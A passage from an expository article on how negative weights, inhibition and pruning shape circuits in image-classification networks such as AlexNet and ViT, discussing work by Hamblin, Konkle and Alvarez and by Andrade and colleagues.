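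In 248 of the 444 photographs, the ratio was above 1 for single channels and below 1 for the sign groups. A claim that a network "cancels the background" is therefore incomplete unless it states how the channels were grouped.

Stronger cancellation doesn't mean that the network handles the background better, either. When Shu blurred the photographs, cancellation increased (the ratio for the sign groups fell from 0.906 to 0.619), but accuracy fell from 87.6% to 25.9%. The net effect of the background, measured by its squared size, rose from 0.0035 to 0.0056 because the contributions grew by more than the extra cancellation removed.

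For other architectures, Shu grouped the contributions by their route through the later layers instead of by the sign of a weight. For a direction estimated from changes of background texture, the ratio was 1.754 in ResNet-50 and, in two vision transformers, 1.113 (Swin-T) and 0.284 (ViT-B/16). Random directions in ViT-B/16 gave 0.277, so that model's strong cancellation isn't specific to backgrounds.

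The same units can also help one decision and hinder another. In ViT-B/16, Shu weakened the response of a group of 384 units to a background change by 10%. This increased the change's average effect on one comparison between classes and reduced its effect on another read from the same output. Weakening another group had the opposite effect. The shifts were tiny, at most 0.0004 in the difference between scores, but they appeared on photographs not used to choose the groups. Whether a group suppresses the background therefore depends on which classes are compared, just as a channel's sign in the output layer depends on the class.

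### Inhibition of near misses

In *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) give negative weights a different role. In the usual account, a network builds a rabbit detector from detectors of ears, eyes and legs. They argue that this account is incomplete because it includes only excitation, and that each unit also has an "inhibitory feature surround", a set of inhibiting features that makes its excitatory response selective.

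Negative weights might also make a unit more selective. A rabbit detector without them would also respond to a hare or a toy donkey, which share some of a rabbit's parts. Negative weights on features that hares or toy donkeys have and rabbits lack would reduce those responses. This differs from the idea that negative weights carry context, and testing it would take a different experiment. Deleting the negative weights might barely change the unit's preferred image but make the unit respond to many images it used to ignore. The experiment would therefore need to measure responses to many images, because a search for the single best image would miss most of the change.

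Hamblin and colleagues tested their account by deleting inhibitory connections ("virtual lesioning") and report that the results support it. Their published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much of a unit's selectivity depends on its negative weights.

AlexNet's conv4:53, a unit that detects concentric circles, gives an example of such a near miss. A right-angled corner touches the matching arc of a circle at both ends, so it should excite a circle detector a little. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022), arcs of many sizes and angles mostly gave this unit a positive pre-activation, but corners gave it a negative one at every size and angle, so something in the network must inhibit the unit's response to corners.

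### Keeping only the connections that matter

To find the connections behind these responses, Hamblin and colleagues reversed the deletion experiment. Instead of removing a chosen sign, they removed whatever the unit could do without. They scored each kernel, the small grid of weights from one channel to another, by

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p} \left| a(p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a(p)} \right|,$$

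where $a(p)$ is what the kernel adds to its target at position $p$, $n$ is the number of positions and $f$ is the response of the unit under study. They then kept the kernels with the highest scores, without retraining the network.

On AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, this preserved the responses of 60 randomly chosen units better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights. In one AlexNet unit, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it were enough to produce responses highly correlated with those of the complete unit across 2,000 photographs. This small circuit mainly detected a magenta dot to the right of centre, although the feature visualisation of the complete unit looked elaborate.

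The score can also use a single image, which isolates the connections behind one response. For the circle detector, the circuits for arcs at two different angles shared less than 10% of their combined kernels, as did two circuits for corners. Each circuit kept its response across sizes but lost it at other angles. The paper describes this as splitting the detector into excitatory and inhibitory parts, but the split is by image, not by the sign of the weights. For example, a circuit that lowers the unit's response to corners may begin with positive weights that build a corner detector and end with a negative weight from that detector to the unit.

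A unit that responded to both terriers and metal cylinders similarly split into two circuits that shared mainly the first layer. As a control, Hamblin and colleagues divided the same images at random into two mixed sets. The resulting circuits overlapped heavily, so the separation came from the two kinds of image and not from the pruning method.

#### Pruning the two signs separately

The score uses absolute values, so it ranks excitatory and inhibitory connections in one list. Keeping only the highest-ranked connections can upset the balance between the two. Suppose a unit receives 10 excitatory contributions of 3 and 28 inhibitory ones of 1, so its sum is 2. Keeping the ten largest contributions leaves only excitation, and the sum rises to 30. Keeping about a quarter of each sign leaves three contributions of +3 and seven of −1, and the sum is still 2.

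Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026), in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, prune positive and negative connections separately for this reason. They also use the loss to decide how much to remove from each layer. With this method they extracted a circuit from AlexNet for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories:

| Property of the circuits | Average or typical value |
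|---|---|
| share of the network that a circuit needs | 6% |
| accuracy compared with the full network | 2% higher |
| share of weights kept in layer 1 | about 93% |
| share of weights kept in layer 6 | 5.2% |
| circuits that contain the median connection in layer 6 | 3 of 1,000 |

The circuits were sparser, more accurate and more consistent than those from earlier methods. Because Andrade and colleagues introduced both changes together, these results don't show how much of the gain comes from balancing the signs. The accuracy gain is also hard to interpret, because a circuit chosen for one category can do better on that category's images simply by assigning more images to it. A fair comparison would also count how often the circuit wrongly assigns other images to that category.

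The circuits for animals and for inanimate things overlap less with each successive convolutional layer. In the late fully connected layers, many connections serve almost only one of the two categories.

### From a group to one weight

Deleting a group of weights can change a detector's output even when deleting any one of them doesn't, so the effect can't be divided among the individual weights. The detector of black-and-white patches from earlier has a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 from each of three colour detectors. On an image where all three colour detectors have an activation of 1, its sum is −2 and its output is zero. Deleting any one of the weights raises the sum to −1, which leaves the output at zero. Deleting all three raises the output to 1.

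Deleting by sign can also make useless weights look important. Suppose two sources are always equally active, and their weights to the target are +5 and −5. Their contributions cancel on every image. Yet deleting only the positive weights lowers the target's sum whenever the sources are active, and deleting only the negative ones raises it. Such a pair would add to the measured importance of both signs.

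Even deleting weights one at a time can fail to reveal what each weight does if the experiment uses the wrong images. According to Andrade and colleagues, the typical connection in AlexNet's sixth layer belongs to the circuits of only three of ImageNet's thousand categories. If deleting it affects only those categories, averaging over all of ImageNet will dilute the effect more than 300-fold.
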